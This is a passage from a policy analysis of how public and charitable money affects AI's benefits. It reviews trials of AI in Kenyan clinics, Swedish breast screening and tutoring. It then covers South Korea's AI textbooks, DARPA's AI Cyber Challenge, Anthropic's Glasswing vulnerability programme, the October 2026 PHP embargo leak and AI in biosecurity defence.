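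With so little money, civilian programmes can do little to change the capabilities of general-purpose models. Companies will train those models for the customers who pay most, and a grant to a cancer laboratory will not alter that. This money can still matter for work that companies have little reason to fund, such as assembling patient data, testing tools in clinics and training staff. A few million dollars can pay for a trial that changes what a national health service buys.

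Governments have far more influence as buyers. The American Medicare programme spent about $1.1 trillion in 2024, more than twice the three companies' forecast. If Medicare spent another $10 billion a year on AI tools with proven benefits, and developers responded as vaccine companies did in Finkelstein's study, private research on such tools would rise by about $600 million a year. This estimate is rough, because software companies may respond differently, but it suggests that the rules for what public insurers pay for could matter more than the size of a research programme.

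### Fewer errors in Nairobi

Language models already do well on written medical cases. In a 2026 study in *Science*, a model outperformed physicians on several tests of clinical reasoning, and the researchers called for trials in real practice, according to DHInsights' *AI vs. physicians* (2026). The most thorough trials of this kind so far come from Penda Health, a network of low-cost private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship.

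Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and returns a green signal for no concern, a yellow one with advice, or a red one with a warning that the officer must acknowledge. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to ask for help, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits. Penda then made the tool run automatically whenever an officer finished a section of the record.

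*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the new version. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging officers to use the tool. But when staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8 percent of the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 percent of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

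Researchers from Kenyan and British institutions, working with three Penda staff, then ran a randomised trial to test whether AI Consult improved patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report randomly assigning 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and telephoned them after three and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned transfer to hospital, a missed diagnosis and death.

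Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. The two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At Zimmerman, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI. But the adjusted result was compatible with anything from a 45 percent reduction in the odds to an 8 percent increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

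Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed the quality of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70 percent higher for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had AI. But some of the improvement may have been in the notes more than in the care, because the doctors were judging written records and officers could copy the tool's suggestions into them. The trial also found no clear difference in antibiotic or antimalarial prescribing, or in the treatment of high blood pressure and child malnutrition.

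Officers also left much of the advice unused, even though the tool was already installed in their clinics, ran automatically and took no extra effort to open. The panel examined 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92 percent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20 percent of these cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72 percent of cases.

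The tool may still be good value. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, though the true effect could be zero. If that estimate is right, the model costs about $8 for each failure avoided, excluding the surrounding software and staff.

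Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works for PATH, the charity that sponsored the trial, told Michigan Public (2026) that a conclusive trial would need about 139,000 people. At the original trial's pace of about 113 patients a day, enrolling that many would take more than three years. GPT-4o had already fallen far behind newer models by the time the results came out in 2026, so a long trial of one model would mostly produce evidence about a product that nobody still used.

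Horizon1000 could avoid much of this delay. If it introduced AI tools to its 1,000 clinics in random order, and clinics recorded the same outcomes before and after, 139 patients per clinic would give a total of 139,000. Randomising whole clinics gives less precise results per patient, but even 1,390 patients would be a modest number for most clinics. The trial could also allow for new models by testing the whole service, including regular upgrades.

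### Breast screening and heart alerts

The strongest evidence for AI in screening comes from Sweden's MASAI trial. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray used to look for breast cancer. In the trial, an AI system scored each image, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women.

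The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds because the earlier screening missed them or they were not yet visible. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's standard for showing that AI was not substantially worse, but did not show that it was better. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and did not increase false alarms. In earlier results from the same trial, screening with AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent and found 29 percent more cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

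Finding more cancers does not always save more lives, because some cancers found by screening would never have caused illness, and treating them does harm. The lower number of invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89, is encouraging, but nobody has yet shown a difference in deaths. The saving in radiologists' time is much better established and is reason enough for many health services to adopt the system.

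One trial has shown a reduction in deaths. Lin and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system in Taiwan that read the heart traces of nearly 16,000 hospital patients and alerted doctors to those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients whose doctors received alerts had died, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. Topol writes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that an alert typically led doctors to move the patient to intensive care, though the exact reason for the benefit was uncertain.

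The Taiwanese patients were much more likely to die than those in Nairobi's clinics, so a trial could detect an effect with fewer patients. The alert also called for a specific response, which the hospital had the beds and staff to provide. In primary care, most patients recover regardless of what the officer writes down, and those who do not may be unable to afford the medicine. A funder that wants measurable health improvements should probably start with severe, common conditions that clinics have the means to treat.

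In another trial, of 2,069 patients at two Chinese medical centres, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. It shortened consultations by about 29 percent. Health systems may buy time-saving tools like this first, because hospitals have more reason to pay for saved time than for an improvement in health that appears months later, when someone else may be responsible for the patient.

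### Tutors and answer machines

Results from trials in education vary just as widely, depending on what pupils do with the model. In 2024, De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria's Edo State. First-year senior secondary pupils worked in pairs on English exercises with Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, while teachers guided them. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025) reports that pupils given a place on the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those without one. The gain was 0.31 standard deviations on a combined test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI.

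The World Bank team equated the gain with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, which sounds like a lot partly because pupils in many poor countries learn so little in a year. The comparison group received no after-school lessons, so the trial measured the combined effect of the chatbot, the teachers and the additional time. The package worked, but pupils might have learned as much if the same teachers had used printed exercises. The gains from One Laptop per Child did not last, and a longer trial would be needed to test whether these do.

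In an experiment at a Turkish high school, Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 pupils practise mathematics with their usual books and notes, a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or a version that teachers had designed to give hints and withhold answers. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the hint-giving version by 127 percent. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17 percent worse than those who had used only books and notes, while those who had used the hint-giving version did about the same.

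Many pupils had asked the plain chatbot for the answer and did not realise that they had learned less. The safeguards in the tutor version prevented most of the harm, but that version did not raise exam results, even though it greatly improved practice scores. A school that judged either tool by pupils' homework would have been wrong about how much it helped them learn.

AI can also support human tutors. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), by Wang and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 American pupils. Some of the tutors were given an AI system that suggested what to ask or explain next. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic than the other pupils were, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. The system cost about $20 per tutor a year.

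In a trial that Google and the education company Eedi reported in late 2025, human tutors checked every message that Google's LearnLM model drafted for pupils in five British secondary schools. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the messages with little or no change. Pupils who had worked with the supervised model solved 66 percent of the first problems on the next topic, while those who had worked with human tutors alone solved 61 percent. The result is promising, but others need to repeat it because the trial had only 165 pupils and Google, the model's developer, helped organise it.

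In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google responded to this evidence by releasing chatbot modes that guide students with questions before giving answers. But a pupil who wants to finish homework quickly can switch the mode off or open another chatbot. Because pupils often want an answer when their parents and schools want them to learn, a market that responds to users will not reliably supply these modes. Schools can require them on school accounts but have little control over pupils' phones.

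### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea skipped small trials. In 2023 its education ministry announced digital textbooks that would use AI to adapt exercises to each pupil and show teachers who was struggling. The ministry wanted to reduce the country's dependence on private tutoring, which gives richer families an advantage. It planned to introduce the books in mathematics, English and computing for selected grades in March 2025 and extend them to more subjects and grades by 2028.

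Rest of World, a technology news outlet, reported that publishers had 12 months to develop the AI textbooks, compared with 18 for printed ones. The government also shortened the review. In 2024, more than 50,000 people signed a petition asking it to delay the books, because they feared the effects of more screen time. Teachers worried about privacy, the quality of the material and extra work.

Politicians then disagreed about the books' legal status. Schools would have to use them if they counted as textbooks, but if they counted as supplementary material, schools could decide for themselves and would have to find the money. In December 2024 the opposition used its majority in the National Assembly to pass a bill removing their textbook status, and the acting president vetoed it. As a compromise, the ministry made the books optional for a year.

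About a third of schools adopted them in March 2025. Nearly all schools in the conservative city of Daegu did so, but fewer than one in ten did in Sejong. Such a large gap probably reflected decisions by regional education authorities more than differences in pupils' needs. Teachers and pupils then complained of technical faults, factual errors and lessons that did not adapt as promised.

In June, South Koreans elected Lee Jae-myung, who had opposed the policy, as president. The assembly removed the books' textbook status in August, after one school term. According to Rest of World, the number of schools using the books fell from 4,095 in the first term to 2,095 in the second. The government had spent about 1.2 trillion won ($850 million) and publishers about 800 billion won more.

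The ministry had no good evidence with which to defend the books, because no large randomised trial had compared pupils who used them with pupils who did not. If it had introduced the books in 200 randomly chosen schools first, it would have learned within a year whether pupils made more progress, and it would have found many of the faults at a small fraction of the cost. The ministry's supporters could say, with some justification, that one term was too short to judge the books and that politics decided their fate.

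The failure also made a useful policy tool less credible. Publishers invested because they expected the government to guarantee them a market, which is a form of pull funding, but they lost much of that market when the law changed. If South Korea promises to buy another new kind of software, companies may want money in advance or a contract that stays in force after an election.

### Where the science came from

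AlphaFold, AI's best-known scientific success, depended on public spending outside AI. For decades, governments paid laboratories to work out the shapes of proteins and deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that scientists founded in 1971. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AlphaFold on that archive, and in 2020 the model solved much of the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its genetic sequence. DeepMind paid for the AI work, but it could not have built the archive in any reasonable time.

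This supports Forethought's advice to fund datasets. The National Science Foundation's $100 million call for AI datasets, which Skinner lists among the Genesis announcements, takes a similar approach. Funding a specialised scientific model is riskier, because a general-purpose model may soon do the same work better.

Private companies are already using AI to develop drugs. Insilico Medicine used it to choose the target and design the molecule for a drug against a fatal lung disease. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The trial was too small and short to prove that the drug slows the disease. Larger trials will take years, because AI cannot yet shorten the time researchers need to observe patients. For medicines, the adoption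 lag therefore depends mostly on trials, regulators and manufacturing.

### What the public and charitable money added

In most of these cases, a company had already built the model. Public agencies and charities mainly paid for data, for testing and for fitting the tool into a clinic or classroom.

| Case | What companies supplied | What public or charitable money added | Would the market have supplied the result? |
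|---|---|---|---|
| Penda's AI Consult | The GPT-4o model | The randomised trial | The tool probably, the randomised trial probably not |
| Swedish breast screening | The AI system | The trial | The system yes, such strong evidence probably not |
| Nigerian tutoring | The Copilot chatbot | Lessons, teachers and the trial | The chatbot yes, the programme no |
| South Korean textbooks | Software from publishers | A guaranteed market, later withdrawn | Some tutoring software, but not a national system |
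| AlphaFold | The model | Decades of protein data | The model perhaps, the data no |

Randomised trials are a good use of a funder's money, because a negative result is useful to clinics everywhere but may ruin the company that paid for the trial. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the Kenyan study one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes, although hundreds of millions of people had already used such models. Even a small part of the $8 billion in the comparison of sums would pay for many more trials.

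However, better software is not always the best use of the money. Before it had any AI, Penda introduced simple rule-based reminders for common conditions, alongside other efforts to improve care. Korom and colleagues report that within a year, the share of visits that followed national guidelines rose from about 40 percent to more than 90 percent. The reminders covered far fewer conditions than AI Consult, but a ministry whose clinics lack electronic records would probably gain more from basic systems like these than from a more capable model.

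### Health, schooling and resilience

None of these trials measured an effect on large-scale risks, such as a pandemic or a major cyberattack, and none of the tools was meant to reduce them. Supporters can still argue that health and education make societies more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from a disaster. Healthy people are more likely to survive a new infection. Clinics with trained staff and reliable records can begin testing and vaccinating sooner. People who read well can follow public health advice more easily and may be harder to deceive.

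The argument is most convincing when tied to a specific mechanism, such as detecting outbreaks from clinic records. About 60 percent of the patients in the Kenyan trial had a fever or another sign of infection, and Penda's clinics handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Software that reads every record could detect an unusual cluster of symptoms and alert health officials. AI Consult does not do this. Somebody would have to build that function, protect patients' privacy and pay for laboratory tests. If it worked, it could shorten the exposure window in a pandemic by a few days or weeks.

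AI could also make health services more resilient by freeing staff time. If it cuts radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, a hospital has more doctors available in an emergency. But a hospital under financial pressure may employ fewer radiologists instead, which would leave it no better prepared than before. It might even be worse off if the AI system failed during a cyberattack. To become more resilient, a health service has to keep some of the staff time it saves and practise working without the software.

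Most projects, though, would probably do little to reduce large-scale risks. A better treatment for Alzheimer's disease, for example, would not help much in a pandemic. Spending the same money on vaccines, masks or software repairs would almost certainly reduce those risks more. Someone who takes Bostrom's view of existential risk therefore has little reason to pay for AI tutors, except to win political support for a wider programme.

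The case for these uses is much stronger when it rests on their direct benefits than on risk reduction. In poorer countries, 60 percent of deaths that good medical care could have prevented are among people who had already reached a clinic or hospital, according to research cited by Agweyu and colleagues. Better decisions by clinic and hospital staff could prevent many of these deaths, whether or not a pandemic comes. A child who learns to read also benefits, even if the world is no safer. Funders can honestly justify such projects by their effects on health and learning, and count them as risk reduction only when the funding has paid for a specific protective function, such as the outbreak alert that Penda's clinics do not yet have.

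## Giving defenders AI capabilities first in cybersecurity and biosecurity

Unlike a tutoring programme, a defence has a deadline under the fourth premise, because people have to adopt the defence before attackers get the capability it guards against.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability first appearing in the most advanced models and its becoming widely available. The buffer exists because only a few companies can afford to build the first system with a new capability, but better methods and cheaper computing soon let many others build an equivalent. Toner doubted that governments could stop this spread for long without very intrusive controls, and wanted them to use the buffer to prepare.

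*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes three approaches to differential access, which means giving defenders better access to AI capabilities than attackers. A developer can promote access for as many defenders as possible, which suits tools that give attackers little help. It can manage access by giving users different levels. For the most dangerous capabilities, it can limit access to a few trusted defenders. Cybersecurity programmes have now tried all three.

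### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best-known publicly funded programme is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that DARPA announced in August 2023 with about $29.5 million in prizes. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025 with systems that searched widely used open-source software for flaws and repaired them without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws for the contest.

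A system earned up to two points for proving that a flaw existed and up to six for a working repair. DARPA was therefore paying mainly for repairs, which are of little use to an attacker. Slow answers earned less, and inaccurate ones reduced a team's score.

Together the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them. The average task cost about $152. Team Atlanta, a group of university and Samsung researchers, won $4 million with 393 points, ahead of the security companies Trail of Bits (219) and Theori (211).

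All seven teams published their systems for anyone to use, and the organisers offered another $1.4 million for integrating the technology into real software. But members of Team Atlanta reported in 2026 that outsiders could barely use any of the seven, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that had shut down when the competition ended. They built a common framework, moved their own system to it, and found ten new flaws in eight projects.

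The contest was good value as a demonstration that machines could repair software as well as break it. It did not test adoption, because the organisers checked the repairs themselves and no team had to persuade a busy maintainer to read a report or accept a patch. The systems also relied on commercial language models, and by April 2026 a general-purpose model could do much of the searching for flaws on its own.

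### Project Glasswing

Anthropic took the most restrictive approach with that model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave access to only about 50 partners. It said no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Anthropic expected other developers to match the model soon.

The lead over other large companies was short. Microsoft and OpenAI each unveiled a flaw-finding system in May, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. Those systems were also aimed at defenders, so the announcements do not show when attackers caught up.

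By late May, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws (those of high or critical severity), and the total exceeded ten thousand. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. In June, Anthropic expanded the programme to roughly 200 partners (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*).

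### From a suspected flaw to an installed repair

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its figures for May show how many findings got through each step.

1. **Discovery.** The model produced 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious.
2. **Checking.** Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, tried to reproduce the flaws and rated them again. They had assessed 1,752 of those that the model called serious. Of these, 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real, and 1,094 (62.4 percent) were both real and serious.
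3. **Reporting.** Anthropic or one of the firms looked for an existing fix and then wrote to the project's maintainers. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, including 175 that it sent unchecked because the maintainers had asked for them. Another 827 were waiting.
4. **Repair.** Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14 percent. A serious flaw took them two weeks on average.
5. **Installation.** Everyone who uses the software then has to install the new version. Anthropic gave no figure for this step, which can be the slowest. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine.

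The 14 percent partly reflects the early date. Under coordinated disclosure, the usual practice, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and waits 90 days before publishing, and most of those periods had not ended. But some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough.

Companies that scanned their own code patched flaws much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses a less capable model, patched more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic did not say how many they had found, so nobody can compare their patch rate with the 14 percent. Still, its explanation for their speed is convincing. A company employs the people who wrote the code, can order them to repair it, and can test and release the fix itself. A volunteer has to check a stranger's report, often after a day's work on something else,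 and then find a fix that suits users they have never met.

Mozilla's results suggest that paid staff matter more than whether the code is open. Firefox is open-source, but Mozilla employs engineers to maintain it and sends updates directly to users.

Anthropic's spending did not match this bottleneck very well, because most of it was in usage credits, which can help maintainers write and test patches but do not pay salaries. It committed up to $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Its Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), added $35 million in credits.

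### The dispute of November 2026

Seven months after Glasswing's launch, its critics and supporters judged it very differently, largely because they used different denominators. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings in open-source software and called the resulting 0.57 percent rate a staggering failure.

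The larger number includes every suspected flaw the model reported. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls these "candidates", which are counted before anyone has checked them. The German technology writer Patrick Cornelißen compared the two sides' figures in *Glasswing* (2026) and found that Garrity's individual numbers were right but that some of his conclusions did not follow. Anthropic counted 629 findings for which a patch had appeared after its report, but only 217 of them had the status "fixed" in its public ledger, which Garrity used.

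| Figure | What it counts | Whose software | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Serious flaws found | Mostly partners' own | April to May |
| At least 129,000 | Verified flaws of any severity | Partners', from a survey of some of them | April to July |
| 5,500 | Verified flaws of any severity | Open-source projects | April to October |
| 37,966 | Candidates, mostly unchecked | Open-source projects | To 2 November |
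| 6,376 | Candidates that outside firms had reviewed | Open-source projects | To 2 November |
| 5,087 | Findings reported to maintainers | 680 open-source projects | To 2 November |
| 629 | Reported findings since patched | Open-source projects | To 2 November |
| 217 | Findings marked "fixed" in the ledger | Open-source projects | To 2 November |

The 629 patches come to about 12 percent of the 5,087 reports maintainers had received. That is a fairer measure of their response than 0.57 percent, but it is still low. The reports average about seven and a half per project. If a project handled them one at a time and each took two weeks, the figure Anthropic gave for serious flaws, clearing them would take about 15 weeks, longer than the usual 90 days.

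In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) also argued that repairs had almost stopped, citing a gain of only 15 in the ledger since September. Anthropic's other count contradicts him. It stood at 421 when he examined it, so it had risen by about half in two months.

The open-source figures all exclude flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products, as Cornelißen pointed out. Anthropic's October figure of 129,000 verified flaws does cover partners' software, but it came from a survey of only some partners. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). "Verified" means that the flaws were real, whether or not anyone had fixed them. Partners have probably repaired many,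 since they control the code, but outsiders cannot check how many.

### How good the reports were

The two sides also disagreed about the quality of the findings. Outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent as serious. Overstated ratings are harmful because maintainers use them to decide what to read first.

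Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a worse experience than the averages suggest. In May, only one of five "confirmed" findings turned out to be a vulnerability, and it was minor. VulnCheck counted 34 later reports to curl that had become public by November. Curl's maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones, and they had yet to assess the other nine. Curl had been through years of close scrutiny, so a scanner would be less likely to find serious flaws there than in a neglected project.

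Human review had become the main constraint. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends reports straight to maintainers who ask for them, without human review. In an early test, professional testers examined 97 findings that the scanner rated serious. They accepted 85, found that 11 duplicated other reports and rejected one (Pogorelec, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 2026). Anthropic recommends the scanner for teams that already keep up with verified reports. That is sensible, but the projects with the fewest staff, which may need the most help, cannot use it.

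Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning service that checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. He has an interest in the comparison, and VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has an interest in its own. Still, the difference in fix rates is large enough to suggest that a few well-checked reports do more good per hour of a maintainer's time than a large unsorted batch.

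### Whether software became safer

The number of serious flaws published by 21 major software organisations in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the pre-Mythos record, according to the research group Epoch AI. Microsoft's July update fixed 622 flaws, the most it had ever fixed at once. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the rise may have come from greater interest in looking for bugs. Other companies' AI tools also contributed.

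The effect on the likelihood of attacks is harder to determine. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws that Garrity could credit to Anthropic. He took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that defenders repaired the flaws before attackers noticed them, which was the programme's purpose. A useful test would compare attacks on software that Glasswing partners had scanned with attacks on similar unscanned software, but no one has published one. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

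Glasswing is therefore a partial success for the fourth premise. It got a new capability to important defenders within weeks, and those with their own engineers used it. It did much less for software maintained by volunteers, which many of the same companies depend on.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, two dangerous flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, tested the whole process. The flaws were related, and both could let a stranger run code on a web server. Calif, a security company working in an OpenAI programme, reported the first problem on 11 August. Another company, Wiz, reported one on 24 August, and OpenAI independently traced the same cause in September.

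Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a small group of volunteers and contractors handles PHP's security, and that someone reads each report and tries to reproduce it before the team gives a verdict. A shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus delayed work on one flaw for months, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

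While they worked, everyone who knew about the flaws was under an embargo, an agreement to keep quiet until the repair was ready. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, describes how it broke down:

- **20 October.** The flaws' official reference numbers leaked. PHP announced that a repair was coming and moved it forward by a day, though distributors were still preparing their versions. Half an hour later Calif mistakenly published a demonstration video.
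- **21 October, morning.** Chainguard, a distributor that had received the patch in confidence, released it to customers more than six hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that attacks had already begun.
- **21 October, later.** PHP released the repair for every version it supports, 71 days after the first report. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) urged everyone to update at once. The foundation also accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo and said that its team had found no working attack in public.

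Both sides had a reasonable argument. If attacks had begun, each hour of delay left customers exposed. But attackers can learn from a patch where to look for the flaw, so releasing one early to a single company's customers put everyone else at greater risk.

Sharing a patch in advance helps distributors prepare, but it also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation in an embargo has a 2 percent chance of leaking. The chance that at least one leaks is about 18 percent with ten organisations and about 64 percent with 50.

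AI makes leaks about software flaws more damaging. Lorenc said that after a researcher mentioned only that a PHP bug was coming, his staff used a leading AI model to find the same flaws that night. Attackers with a comparable model could presumably have done the same. Withholding the details of a flaw used to offer protection because few people had the skill and time to rediscover it from a hint. Where AI has removed that barrier, maintainers have to plan for an attack within hours of a hint rather than weeks.

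By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget. But one of the quick October fixes was incomplete and led to one of the seven further critical flaws that PHP repaired in November, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

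### Defences against biological threats

In biosecurity, defenders can act before anyone has a dangerous organism, while an outbreak is still small, or after it has spread. AI can help at each stage, but much more at some than at others.

The earliest opportunity is screening DNA orders. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The companies in the main industry group say they account for about 80 percent of the world market. When screening is voluntary, a buyer can turn to a supplier that screens less carefully, so many biosecurity researchers want governments to require it.

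Screening programs can have flaws, like any other software. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that some programs missed harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The researchers told the programs' makers privately, and most updated their software before publication. The improved programs caught about 97 percent of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. Coordinated disclosure worked much as it does in cybersecurity, and it went more smoothly than it did for PHP because only a few organisations had to install the update.

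Health agencies can also monitor for outbreaks by reading the genetic material in sewage, or in samples from air travellers, and looking for organisms that are new or spreading unusually fast. AI can help pick out a suspicious sequence among millions of harmless ones. If infections double every three days, a warning nine days earlier lets the response begin when one eighth as many people are infected. But somebody has to collect the samples, run the machines and have the authority to act on an alarm.

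Vaccines show the limits of faster design. Moderna chose the sequence for its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic code in January 2020. American regulators authorised it about eleven months later. Trials and manufacturing took almost all of that time, so an AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved at most two days. AI could save more time by choosing better candidates or planning trials, and by designing vaccines against whole families of viruses before an outbreak.

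CEPI, an international vaccine funder, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, which would be much faster than in 2020. But an unchecked outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold in that time, so people also need protection that works against an unknown disease, such as good masks, filtered air and protective equipment for essential workers.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

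In October 2026 the UK announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, with AI companies contributing usage credits and access to their models. The lab extends differential access from computer security to biology by letting government scientists use capable models to study threats that companies would not want the public to explore. The lab is too new to have produced results.

Whether the contributions come as cash or credits matters as much as their total. Credits are useful for analysing sequences, improving screening software and designing candidate vaccines, but they cannot buy laboratory equipment or a stockpile. Their face value may also exceed what they cost the company that gives them. A fair account of the lab's budget would therefore list cash and credits separately.

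Physical protection can also be affordable at this scale. If a reusable respirator, a close-fitting mask with replaceable filters, cost £20, £100 million would buy five million of them. That would be enough to give every National Health Service employee in England about three, or to equip one in 14 people across the UK. A stockpile would serve a different purpose from the lab, but the respirators would work whichever disease arrived, and AI progress would not make them obsolete.

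*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report of August 2026, takes its title from another argument for preparing in advance, that attackers who expect to achieve little have less reason to attack. Strategists have long called this deterrence by denial, as distinct from threatening to punish an attacker afterwards. It should work best against governments, which weigh the consequences of an attack and can see how well prepared their enemies are. It is much less reliable against someone who wants to cause fear regardless of the consequences, and it has no effect on accidents or natural outbreaks. The same preparations would still reduce the harm in all these cases.

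### Software speed and physical speed

IFP argues that faster defences may be enough in cybersecurity, but not in parts of biosecurity, because protection spreads differently in the two fields. Once someone has written a good software patch, copying it costs almost nothing. A company can test it automatically and send it to a million computers in a day. As AI improves, it can find the flaw, write the repair and run the tests faster. Each extra mask or vaccine dose, however, takes materials, factory production and transport. People also need time to develop immunity after vaccination, however quickly scientists designed the vaccine.

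Attackers in biology face physical obstacles too, because they need materials, equipment and practical skill. This gives defenders more time than the spread of information alone would suggest. But once a disease is spreading, defenders still have to protect people one by one, even if the attacker does nothing more.

Glasswing and PHP show that the argument is too optimistic about software. AI found flaws within hours, but people took weeks or months to check and repair them. Some computers, such as those that control power stations and water systems, are also hard to update because a faulty patch could interrupt a vital service. Anthropic made a similar concession when it announced a programme for such systems, which it said were "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*).

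The contrast between software and physical protection is therefore a matter of degree. Biosecurity uses some software that can be updated quickly, such as DNA-screening programs, and cybersecurity sometimes requires new hardware, such as a control computer for a water plant. A more useful question for funders is how much of the protection can be in place before anyone knows the particular threat. Air filters, respirators and software that limits the damage from undiscovered flaws can all be in place by then. Patches and disease-specific vaccines can be made only after the threat is known, so their value depends on how quickly people can make and deploy them.

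### Who counts as a defender

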